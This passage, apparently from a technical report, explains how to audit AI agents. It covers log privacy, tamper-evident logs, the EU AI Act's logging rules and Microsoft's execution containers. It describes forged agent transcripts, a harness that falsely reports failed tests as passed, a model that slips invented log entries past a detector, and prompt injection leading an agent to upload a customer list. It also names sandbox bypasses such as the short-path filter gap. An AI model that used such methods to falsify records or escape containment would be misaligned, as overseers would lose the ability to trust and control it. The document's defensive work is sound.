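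Claude Code's exported log records less by default. It includes the length of a prompt but not its text, and omits commands and other tool arguments. If an administrator turns on those details, the log records commands in full, including any passwords in them, but cuts off other arguments after 512 characters. The log can therefore expose private text and still lack the part an investigator needs.

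Metadata can be sensitive too. Even when Cowork sends no content, its events include the paths of the folders a user has connected, and a folder name such as `divorce` can reveal private information. Claude Code can also report how long a user spends actively typing and reading replies. An employer could use this to monitor staff, although an investigation of the agent would rarely need it.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing keyed hashes of identifiers in the main log and keeping the full text in a separate store that is encrypted or has restricted access. An ordinary hash of a file path gives little protection, because anyone can hash likely paths and compare the results. With a keyed hash, only someone who has the key can do this. Screenshots need a different method, such as cropping them or covering personal details before storage.

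The kernel's logs require similar restrictions. Landlock's records cover every sandboxed program on the computer, so Salaün warns administrators to let only trusted users read them. On a shared computer, Alice should be able to see what her own agent did without seeing Bob's files. This requires a separate program that filters the log for her.

Deleting old text protects people but can remove the evidence of where an agent's notes came from. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but a note that an agent saved from one of them may influence its actions for years. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the relevant part of a conversation for as long as the agent keeps the note. If a customer asks for their data to be deleted, the operator should remove both the note and the text it came from.

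## Proving what the agent did

Suppose Bob objects to the new README.md, and Alice shows him that morning's log. According to one entry, `build.sh`, which her agent started under the account `drafter`, rewrote the file at 9:00:07. Alice might use this entry to support five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The entry is authentic: it comes from the program named as its writer | A signature or tag that only that program could have made |
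| Nobody has altered the entry | A hash chain or tree whose latest hash somebody else holds |
| No entry is missing | A second record of every action, outside the first writer's control |
| The named agent caused the action | An identity that the kernel attached to the process and that nobody else uses |
| Alice authorised the action | An approval of that script and that file, made before the action and recorded outside the agent |

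Cryptography can show that a log entry is authentic and unaltered, but it can't by itself show that the entry is true or that the log is complete.

### Hash chains

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

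h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The chain starts from a fixed value h(0), such as a row of zeros. The table shows a log with three entries and invented four-character hashes. An intruder has changed the second entry so that the script appears only to have read README.md.

| i | Original entry | Stored h(i) | Entry now | Recomputed h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice approves `build.sh` | 4e1a | Unchanged | 4e1a |
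| 2 | `build.sh` writes README.md | 9b07 | `build.sh` reads README.md | 61f2 |
| 3 | Kernel blocks write to `notes.txt` | c35d | Unchanged | 0ad8 |

Anyone who recomputes the hashes will get 61f2 for the second entry, which doesn't match the stored 9b07. If the intruder also replaces that stored hash, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because its hash depends on the second entry's hash.

But the intruder can replace the third hash too, since calculating H requires no secret, and the rewritten log is then a valid chain. The intruder could also delete the third entry, which would leave a valid chain of two entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' work in genetic design, therefore lets a checker supply the number of entries and the latest hash from a separate source. If Bob had noted "3 entries, c35d" that morning, he could detect both attacks.

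A hash chain can still be verified after private data is deleted if the chain was calculated from digests of the data rather than the data itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls on a separate computer, builds its chain this way, so an operator can later erase the stored content.

### Forward-secure keys

A logging program could tag each hash with an HMAC, the keyed function used in macaroons, so that an intruder without the key couldn't recompute the chain. But an intruder who takes over the computer may find the key there. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), address this by changing the key after every entry:

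1. The logging computer shares a starting key, A(1), with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For entry i, it calculates h(i) and the tag HMAC(A(i), h(i)).
3. It calculates the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i).

If an intruder takes over after the third entry, the logging computer has only A(4). The intruder can't calculate A(2) from it, so can't create a valid tag for a changed second entry. The trusted computer still has A(1), so it can calculate every key and check the whole log. When logging ends normally, the program writes a closing entry and erases the last key. An intruder with A(4) could delete the third entry but couldn't put a valid closing entry in its place.

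This method can't prevent deletion, and it detects deletion only when the log reaches the trusted computer. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. An intruder who has taken over the logging computer can also make it log anything.

Schneier and Kelsey's method requires the logging program to be uncompromised at first. The harness is a poor choice for this program because a prompt injection could make it run a command that steals the current key. The kernel's audit system is better protected, as long as the agent can't become root. If the computer has a reliable connection to the trusted computer, sending each entry there immediately is simpler. Schneier and Kelsey intended their method for machines without such a connection.

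### Tree-structured logs

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. Auditors therefore have to check it often, which is slow with a hash chain because they must process every entry between two known hashes. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. For four entries, the logger calculates:

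- a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)
- e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)
- root = H(e, f)

The logger signs and publishes the root. To prove later that the second entry is in the log, it supplies the entry and the hashes a and f. The auditor calculates b from the entry, e from a and b, and the root from e and f, and compares the result with the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

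The logger can also prove that today's root and yesterday's root cover the same entries up to yesterday. It does this by sending the auditor just enough hashes to rebuild both roots. A logger that had rewritten or cut off the earlier entries couldn't produce this proof.

Someone still has to request the proofs, and at least one auditor has to be honest. A dishonest logger could also fork the log, keeping two versions and showing one to Alice and the other to Bob. Each version would pass every check until Alice and Bob compared their roots.

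### Outside witnesses and attestation

An outside witness, such as a business partner, a timestamping service or a public log, keeps a copy of the latest root or hash. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so Alice's privacy is safe. However, an intruder can still rewrite anything recorded since the last copy.

Hardware attestation provides evidence of which logging program the computer loaded. A security chip or processor signs a digest of the loaded software, using a key that never leaves the hardware. A verifier compares this digest with that of a published version of the program. If they match, the operator started the published program and not one modified to omit entries.

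| Remedy | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-secure keys | Detection of changes to entries made before a takeover | The trusted computer, and the logger's honesty and erasure of old keys until the takeover |
| Tree-structured log | Short proofs that an entry is present and that old entries are unchanged | At least one honest auditor who checks and compares roots |
| Outside witness | Detection of rewriting or deletion before the last copy | The witness's honesty and availability |
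| Hardware attestation | Evidence that the computer loaded the published logging program | The hardware's maker and key, and the program's freedom from exploitable bugs |

None of these remedies ensures that every action reaches the logging program.

### Tamper-evident logs for agents

Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 study of agent records cites a system that combines several of these methods. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls and adds each event to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a tree with the root M(t) and links it to the previous batch:

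R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

It then publishes the 32 bytes of R(t) on a public blockchain, which serves as the witness. The private content stays in a separate encrypted store with a different key for each event. An operator can therefore show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the others.

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the middle and two at the very end. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each version detected.

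| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Deleting an entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Reordering entries | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Creating a fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed only the last entry, one of the ten positions tested. At random positions it would miss about one entry in 10,000, but intruders don't choose at random, and the latest entries are the most likely to record their break-in. The trees caught the last entry too, because the program had already stored the original hashes when it completed the batch. This works only if the intruder can't also change those hashes, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether the end of the log was cut off after a takeover requires a copy on another computer. The percentages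 therefore show that the program works as designed under these conditions, but they don't measure how often it would catch a real intruder.

The study's detailed results show that a plain log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. The protections and the more detailed record format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The study's summary presents the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the amounts added, and Shah and Kathrotia repeat these figures. One event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the program also prepared and signed a blockchain transaction, which a finished product could do in the background.

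Publishing a root after every 100 events would cost about $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log. Publishing after every ten events would shorten this to 10 seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. Bindschaedler and colleagues based these estimates on 100 test transactions and assumed prices, so real costs will vary.

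Alice's employer could investigate its own agents without a blockchain, using a hash chain on write-once storage, which Bindschaedler and colleagues consider sufficient for that purpose. For two companies that both trust a timestamping service, that service may be simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a third party to vouch for the log.

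Shah and Kathrotia also describe AEGIS, which holds high-risk tool calls for a person's approval and records each decision in a signed hash chain. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a whole agent session, obtains a timestamp from an outside service and adds the record to a tree.

### Missing and invented entries

Bindschaedler and colleagues say their design doesn't guarantee a complete log, since the recorder can't log an action that bypasses it. A log can also be false when it is first written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made its harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. They also reviewed 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

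Log entries also go missing without an attack. When a model replies with several tool calls, the research agent SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for just one call, but it records neither the original reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked people and models whether the records had been tampered with. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals.

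Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed one logger between the harness and the model and another where the harness started programs and changed files. A simple program looked for entries that appeared in only one record. With rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it did find calls that SWE-agent had really dropped.

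The second logger also exposed a deception that was harder to detect. In one experiment, a modified harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The test program's exit code, recorded separately, revealed the failure in all 11 cases.

The operator could still rewrite the second record, but the company that runs the model may have its own copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved this copy for 708 model calls, and every one matched their log exactly. However, an attacking model that had been given the rules got 35 invented entries past the first version of the method by repeating genuine sentences. After a one-line correction, the attacking model failed in all 50 further attempts. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so longer tasks may cause problems that these tests missed.

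This is strong evidence for keeping the harness's transcript and the kernel's log separately and comparing them. On Alice's computer, the kernel could record every change to her project files, whether or not the harness records it too. Emails and payments would need a different second record, such as the mail server's or the bank's.

### Who acted and who approved

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an invented example to show which records can settle a dispute. A firm promises that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the promise testable, Zhao and colleagues narrow it to emails with attachments sent in March, and require an approval that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the approval server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

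| Email | What the logs contain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came before the email | It followed the policy |
| Second | The agent logged a click in its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | It broke the policy |
| Third | The agent's entry names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Unknown |
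| Fourth | The gateway logged an email that is missing from the agent's signed log | Unknown, because a person could have sent it from the same account |

The second email alone disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim would require a log that shows an approval for every email in March and would have captured any email sent without one. An auditor should therefore be able to answer "unknown". Counting the third email as a violation would treat a lost record as proof that nobody approved it, and counting it as compliant would reward the firm for losing the record.

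The fourth email shows why an agent needs its own account. The kernel's entry contains `drafter`'s user ID, which connects the script to the account of Alice's agent, and Alice's login ID, which connects it to her login session. A reference to the delegation record would also identify the run. The transcript is weaker evidence because the harness wrote it, and the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted forged entries in their own transcripts.

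The same applies to Alice's approval. The harness wrote the tool-log entry that records her click on "Yes", so an attacker who controlled the harness could have forged it. A trusted launcher or an operating-system dialog should record the approval instead.

### Intent and understanding

Suppose an instruction hidden in a web page leads Alice's agent to upload a customer list. A complete and unaltered log would show that her agent uploaded it while working for her. It wouldn't show whether she wanted the upload or what the page's author intended.

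The model's stated reason may itself come from the page. The log can show that the agent read the page before uploading the list, but not that the page caused the upload. An investigator could get better evidence by running the same conversation many times in a sandbox, with and without the page, and comparing how often the agent tries to upload the list.

Similarly, a signed approval can prove that somebody used Alice's key to approve a particular script, but not that she understood what the script would do. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to refuse a dangerous command, and even a perfect log of their approvals wouldn't have shown who had read the prompt. Logging the exact text on the screen and how long it was visible would help a little. Approving a long command after half a second suggests that Alice didn't read it, although waiting a minute doesn't show that she did.

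Zhao and colleagues recommend asking people to approve a defined batch of actions instead of each one, partly because constant confirmations may make them trust the system too readily. Batch approval may improve the decision, but the signature still proves only that somebody made the decision. Shah and Kathrotia likewise distinguish finding the technical cause of a failure from deciding who is legally responsible. A court might hold Alice's employer responsible for an upload that she did not intend or understand.

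### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, they must also include:

- the start and end of each use;
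- the database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Providers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for high-risk purposes in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For high-risk systems used as safety components of regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Being able to run commands doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. These rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not Alice's diagram agent.

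Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention hash chains, outside witnesses or a second record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary system logs aren't enough to comply in high-risk work, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or poor human oversight, which such logs don't capture. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company that wants its logs to serve as evidence therefore needs to do more than Article 12 explicitly requires.

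## How Windows combines accounts, containers and logs for agents

Since October 2025, Microsoft has been adding alternatives to running AI agents with their users' full permissions. Developers can build their agents to use separate accounts, containers that restrict an agent even under its user's account, and reports of what those containers block.

### From agent accounts to execution containers

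In October 2025, Microsoft announced the agent workspace and Windows accounts for agents. The workspace is a separate session in which an agent has its own desktop. The agent can click and type in ordinary apps there while the user keeps working, and Windows attributes the agent's actions to the agent's account. The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that had access to a few personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads.

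Coding agents rarely need a desktop. They run many short commands on files their users are also editing, so a quick start matters more. At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft previewed a more general design, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that the developer defines what an agent may use, and Windows enforces those limits with a form of isolation suited to the work. MXC became generally available on October 7, 2026, with four types of container.

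| Container | What separates the agent from its user | Intended for | Status at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Restrictions on a process in the user's own session | Short commands and generated code | Released |
| Session | A different account and desktop | Long tasks and apps with windows | Released |
| WSL | A Linux environment running on Windows | Linux programming tools | Released |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine | Riskier work | Experimental |

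Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* points out that each agent's developer has to integrate MXC and decide which work to run inside it. Updating Windows therefore doesn't put existing agents into containers. Microsoft lists GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw among the products that had integrated MXC at release, with Claude Code to follow. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, session containers need a newer build of Windows than process containers do.

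### How a process container starts

Suppose Alice's coding agent runs `build.cmd`, a script that rewrites README.md and also tries to overwrite `notes.txt`. The agent program gives MXC a policy for the command. In the format that Microsoft published with the preview, it might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths":  ["C:\\Users\\alice\\project"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Users\\alice\\project\\README.md"]
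  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 60000
}
```

The script may read the whole project but change only README.md. It has no network access and must finish within a minute. A working policy would also list the folders containing the tools the script uses.

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traced how the preview's code turned such a policy into restrictions. On Windows it relied on AppContainer, a sandbox that Microsoft originally built for apps from its store. MXC prepared the container in this order:

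1. **Identity.** MXC registered a name for the container and got a security identifier for it, called a package SID. The same name always produces the same identifier.
2. **Capabilities.** In Windows, these are named permissions for a class of resource, not references to a single object. MXC added one that marks the container as an agent's, and added `internetClient` only if the policy allowed network access.
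3. **File and network rules.** MXC tied the permitted paths to the package SID. It could do the same with firewall rules, so that blocking a website for the agent didn't block it for Alice's browser.
4. **Suspended start.** Windows created the process without letting it run. The process got a fresh set of environment variables, so it didn't inherit any passwords stored in the agent program's own.
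5. **Interface limits.** MXC attached the remaining restrictions, which could stop the process from reading the clipboard or simulating key presses. Only then did it let the process run.

The restrictions took effect before the script's first instruction ran. A program that started before its limits applied could open a forbidden file in the meantime and might keep that access.

The token for `build.cmd` contains Alice's identifier and the package SID. Windows lets `build.cmd` open a file only if the file's access control list grants that access to both Alice and the package.

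| Request by `build.cmd` | Alice's permissions | The package's permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `notes.txt` | yes | yes | allowed |
| Write README.md | yes | yes | allowed |
| Write `notes.txt` | yes | no | refused |
| Read Alice's login keys | yes | no | refused |

This resembles the compound principal "Drafter for Alice", but an administrator could give that principal permissions that Alice lacked. A process container can only subtract from Alice's permissions, so it is harder to misconfigure dangerously.

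Holmwood found three ways the preview could enforce the file rules. In the first, available on some Windows builds, MXC passed the whole policy to the operating system in one call. The second used a Windows component that checks a container's file access, but the standard build of MXC didn't include it. The third added entries for the package SID to the access control lists of Alice's own files and removed them afterwards.

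The third method can leave access entries behind after a run. *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (2026), a blog post on the preview's code, notes that MXC used this method by default where the better ones were missing, and that it ignored clean-up errors and relied on the next start to try again. If that also failed, a later container with the same name could use the leftover entries, because it would have the same package SID. A developer can avoid this by giving the container a new name for each run, which also makes runs easier to tell apart in a log.

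The post also found that the same policy could cause an error under one method and block access under another, and that the calling program could not tell from the policy file which method applied. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes that follows the project, reports that the released version enforces lists of forbidden paths with or without the newer Windows call.

### Enforcement, learning and permissive modes

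Developers rarely know in advance every file that a command needs, so MXC has three modes, which Clubic describes. The JSON reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

| Mode | An operation outside the policy | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Blocked | No report |
| Learning | Blocked | Each refused attempt |
| Permissive | Allowed | Each operation that the policy would have blocked |

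Permissive mode lifts only MXC's restrictions. If Bob's files are closed to Alice, her agent still can't open them.

In learning mode, Windows refuses the write to `notes.txt`, and MXC adds an entry to the report. It might contain the following, though the field names here are invented:

```
{ "time": "2026-12-05T09:00:07.512Z",
  "container": "alice-diagram-run-42",
  "process": "cmd.exe",  "operation": "write",
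  "path": "C:\\Users\\alice\\project\\notes.txt",
  "result": "denied" }
```

The change to README.md doesn't appear because the policy allowed it. To investigate it, Alice would need the Windows event tracing or Defender records described earlier. Learning mode is better when refusals matter as evidence, since it blocks as much as enforcement mode. The reports are ordinary JSON, so she should copy them to another computer promptly if she may need to prove that nobody edited them.

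MXC also has an audit option that runs a tool, records which resources it uses and writes a policy from that record. According to the notes on MXC, this switches the sandbox off for the run, and Microsoft warns against using it on untrusted code. The option suits a build script that does the same thing every time. An agent's next task could need files that it didn't use in the audited run, so the policy would leave them out. If a prompt injection took effect during the run, the sandbox would not block the agent's harmful actions, and the new policy would permit them again.

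### Session containers

For longer tasks, a session container gives the agent a different Windows account. In the preview code that Holmwood examined, the process for Alice's project would be as follows:

1. The agent program registers with the Windows service that manages these sessions.
2. The service creates a user account for the agent and chooses its name.
3. The program asks the service to share Alice's project folder with the new account.
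4. The service starts the session and runs the command as the new user. MXC passes the command's input and output between the session and the agent program.
5. When the work is finished, the service stops the session and deletes the account.

By default, the new account can't open Alice's user profile, her part of the Windows registry (a database of settings) or the secrets that Windows encrypts for her account. The session also has its own desktop, clipboard and input, so a command the agent runs can't click "Allow" in a dialog on Alice's screen. Holmwood could not determine exactly what the account may do elsewhere on the computer, because the Windows component that sets the account's privileges was still unreleased.

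Sharing is less precise than the file rules of a process container. When the service shares a folder, the agent gets access to everything below it, so Alice's agent could also change `notes.txt` unless she moved README.md to its own folder. In June, a request to share `C:\` would have opened most of the disk to the agent, so MXC's developers added a filter that silently dropped requests for drive roots and the main system folders. The filter compared text, so it stopped `C:\Program Files` but not `C:\PROGRA~1`, an older short name for the same folder. The developers called the filter an emergency measure and wanted a proper fix in Windows itself.

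### How much of a delegation record Windows keeps

The released containers provide the following parts of a delegation record, together with evidence of what the agent did:

| Part | Process container | Session container |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Yes: the token contains Alice's identifier | Partly: another record has to link the account to Alice |
| Scope | Yes, for files and connections | Partly: whole folders |
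| Duration | Partly: a time limit for each command | Partly: until the agent program ends the session |
| Approval | No | No |
| Trigger | No | No |
| Proof | Partly: refusals, in learning mode | Partly: actions under the agent's own account |

The process container is better for recording which user the agent acts for, while the session container is better for separating the agent's actions from the user's in ordinary logs. If an agent acting for the user `alice` runs a command in a process container, a log that stores only the account name will show `alice`, even though the token also held a package SID.

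With a session container, the log identifies the agent, but the agent's account may no longer exist when somebody reads the entry. Windows doesn't reuse security identifiers, so the entry can't refer to any other account. However, a reader can trace it to Alice only if the agent program or an administrator recorded the link between her and the account while the account still existed.

Like the `alice-drafter` account, the session's account doesn't record which request or approval led to each change. Microsoft leaves confirmation of sensitive actions to the agent's developer. The developer would have to log each approval separately, with the container's name or another identifier that links the approval to the container.

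### Features that Microsoft has announced but not released

Microsoft plans to connect the containers to three of its business products: Entra, which manages identities; Intune, which manages company computers; and Agent 365, which oversees a company's agents. Its announcements often present these plans alongside finished features.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Process and session containers | Released October 7, 2026 |
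| Reports in learning and permissive modes | Released for process containers on Windows |
| Intune policies for process containers | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Entra identities that separate agents' actions from users' | Still in the future tense in late November 2026 |
| Tags on an agent's processes and tokens | Described as possible, with no format or date |
| Agent 365 for local agents | Discovery announced in May 2026; controls for individual agents still to come in October |

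In June, Microsoft wrote that companies "can use" Intune to require MXC isolation. By October, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), such policies for process containers were due "soon". They would let administrators set limits that apply regardless of what the agent's developer allowed. As a partial substitute, companies that use GitHub Copilot can already manage a separate set of policies for Copilot's own sandbox through Intune, according to GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes*.

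*Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, a copy of the company's October announcement, presents identity as the part of the design that "makes clear which agent acted". Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft left the identity controls for later. As it stood on November 25, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still said that Entra, the company's identity service, "will help" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The June code could already pass a short-lived Entra credential to the session service without storing it. Once the feature works, a security team could cut off a compromised agent without cutting off the employee it works for.

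The same page says that an agent's processes and tokens "can be tagged for attribution". This matters most for coding agents, because in Microsoft's example the agent runs in the user's session, where the account name can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Child processes inherit their parent's token, so a tag on the token could carry over to every command the agent runs, much as the login ID does on Linux. If the tag referred to a full delegation record, that record would supply the approval and trigger missing from the logs. A tag that only marked a process as an agent's would improve the logs but still leave out the approval and trigger.

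### Whether a container is a security boundary

The preview came with a warning that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that MXC sometimes generated policies that allowed too much.

If a reported flaw in Windows violates the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, Microsoft may fix it in a security update. Otherwise, users have to wait for a later version of Windows. Microsoft's list of security boundaries has long included AppContainer and the separation between user accounts. The doubt in June was therefore more about MXC's own code, which has to translate a policy into the right AppContainer settings, than about the Windows mechanisms beneath it.

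On October 6, the day before the release, Microsoft removed the warning that developers should not rely on MXC as a boundary, according to the notes on MXC. Removing it doesn't commit Microsoft to treating every escape as a boundary violation, and the notes report that no container type changed at the same time. The notes still recommend MXC as protection against accidents, but not against a determined attacker.

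This is sensible advice for process containers, where the agent's commands share a kernel with everything else Alice runs. Untrusted code should run in a virtual machine, but MXC's virtual machines are still experimental. Companies can instead use Windows 365 for Agents, a released service that runs the agent on a disposable cloud computer, though the agent works away from the user's local files.

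### Microsoft's case and its critics

Microsoft argues that the operating system has to set an agent's limits because the model generates new code for each request, and nobody can inspect that code in advance. It also expects companies to need different isolation for a coding agent than for one that processes customer data, but wants developers to write policies for both in the same way. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) summarises the company's view that containment, identity and management all belong in the operating system. The analyst Mitch Ashley, in Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, considers the attribution of actions to an identity the most important part, and it is also the least finished.

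The general argument for limits outside the model is sound, and the experiments on coding agents described earlier support it. Microsoft's announcement includes partner endorsements of MXC, but no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how many ordinary tasks it breaks.

After MXC's release, Simon Willison pointed out on the forum Hacker News that a common layer over different operating systems can offer only what each system enforces. On macOS, for example, MXC can't limit an agent to particular websites, though Anthropic's sandbox can, using the same Apple mechanism. A developer who tests a policy on Windows therefore can't assume that it protects users on a Mac.

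Others distrusted the code. One commenter counted about 350,000 lines, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even half that is far too much to meet Anderson's size criterion. The kernel does the checking, but a mistake in MXC's translation would make the kernel enforce the wrong policy. One person claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked, so the claim deserves little weight. A supporter replied that each system's sandbox is difficult to set up correctly and that developers who tried it alone would probably do worse, which is a strong argument for using MXC if the team is small.

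A more serious weakness is that developers can leave parts of an agent outside the container. GitHub (2026) explains that once a user turns on Copilot's local sandbox, the shell commands Copilot starts run with restricted access. Copilot's built-in file tools, however, run inside the Copilot program, which isn't in the sandbox. These tools check the same policy in their own code, but Windows doesn't enforce it for them. A flaw in that check could let the agent change `notes.txt` even if the shell can't write to it. Running the whole agent program in a session container would close that gap, because Windows would then check every file operation against the agent's own account.
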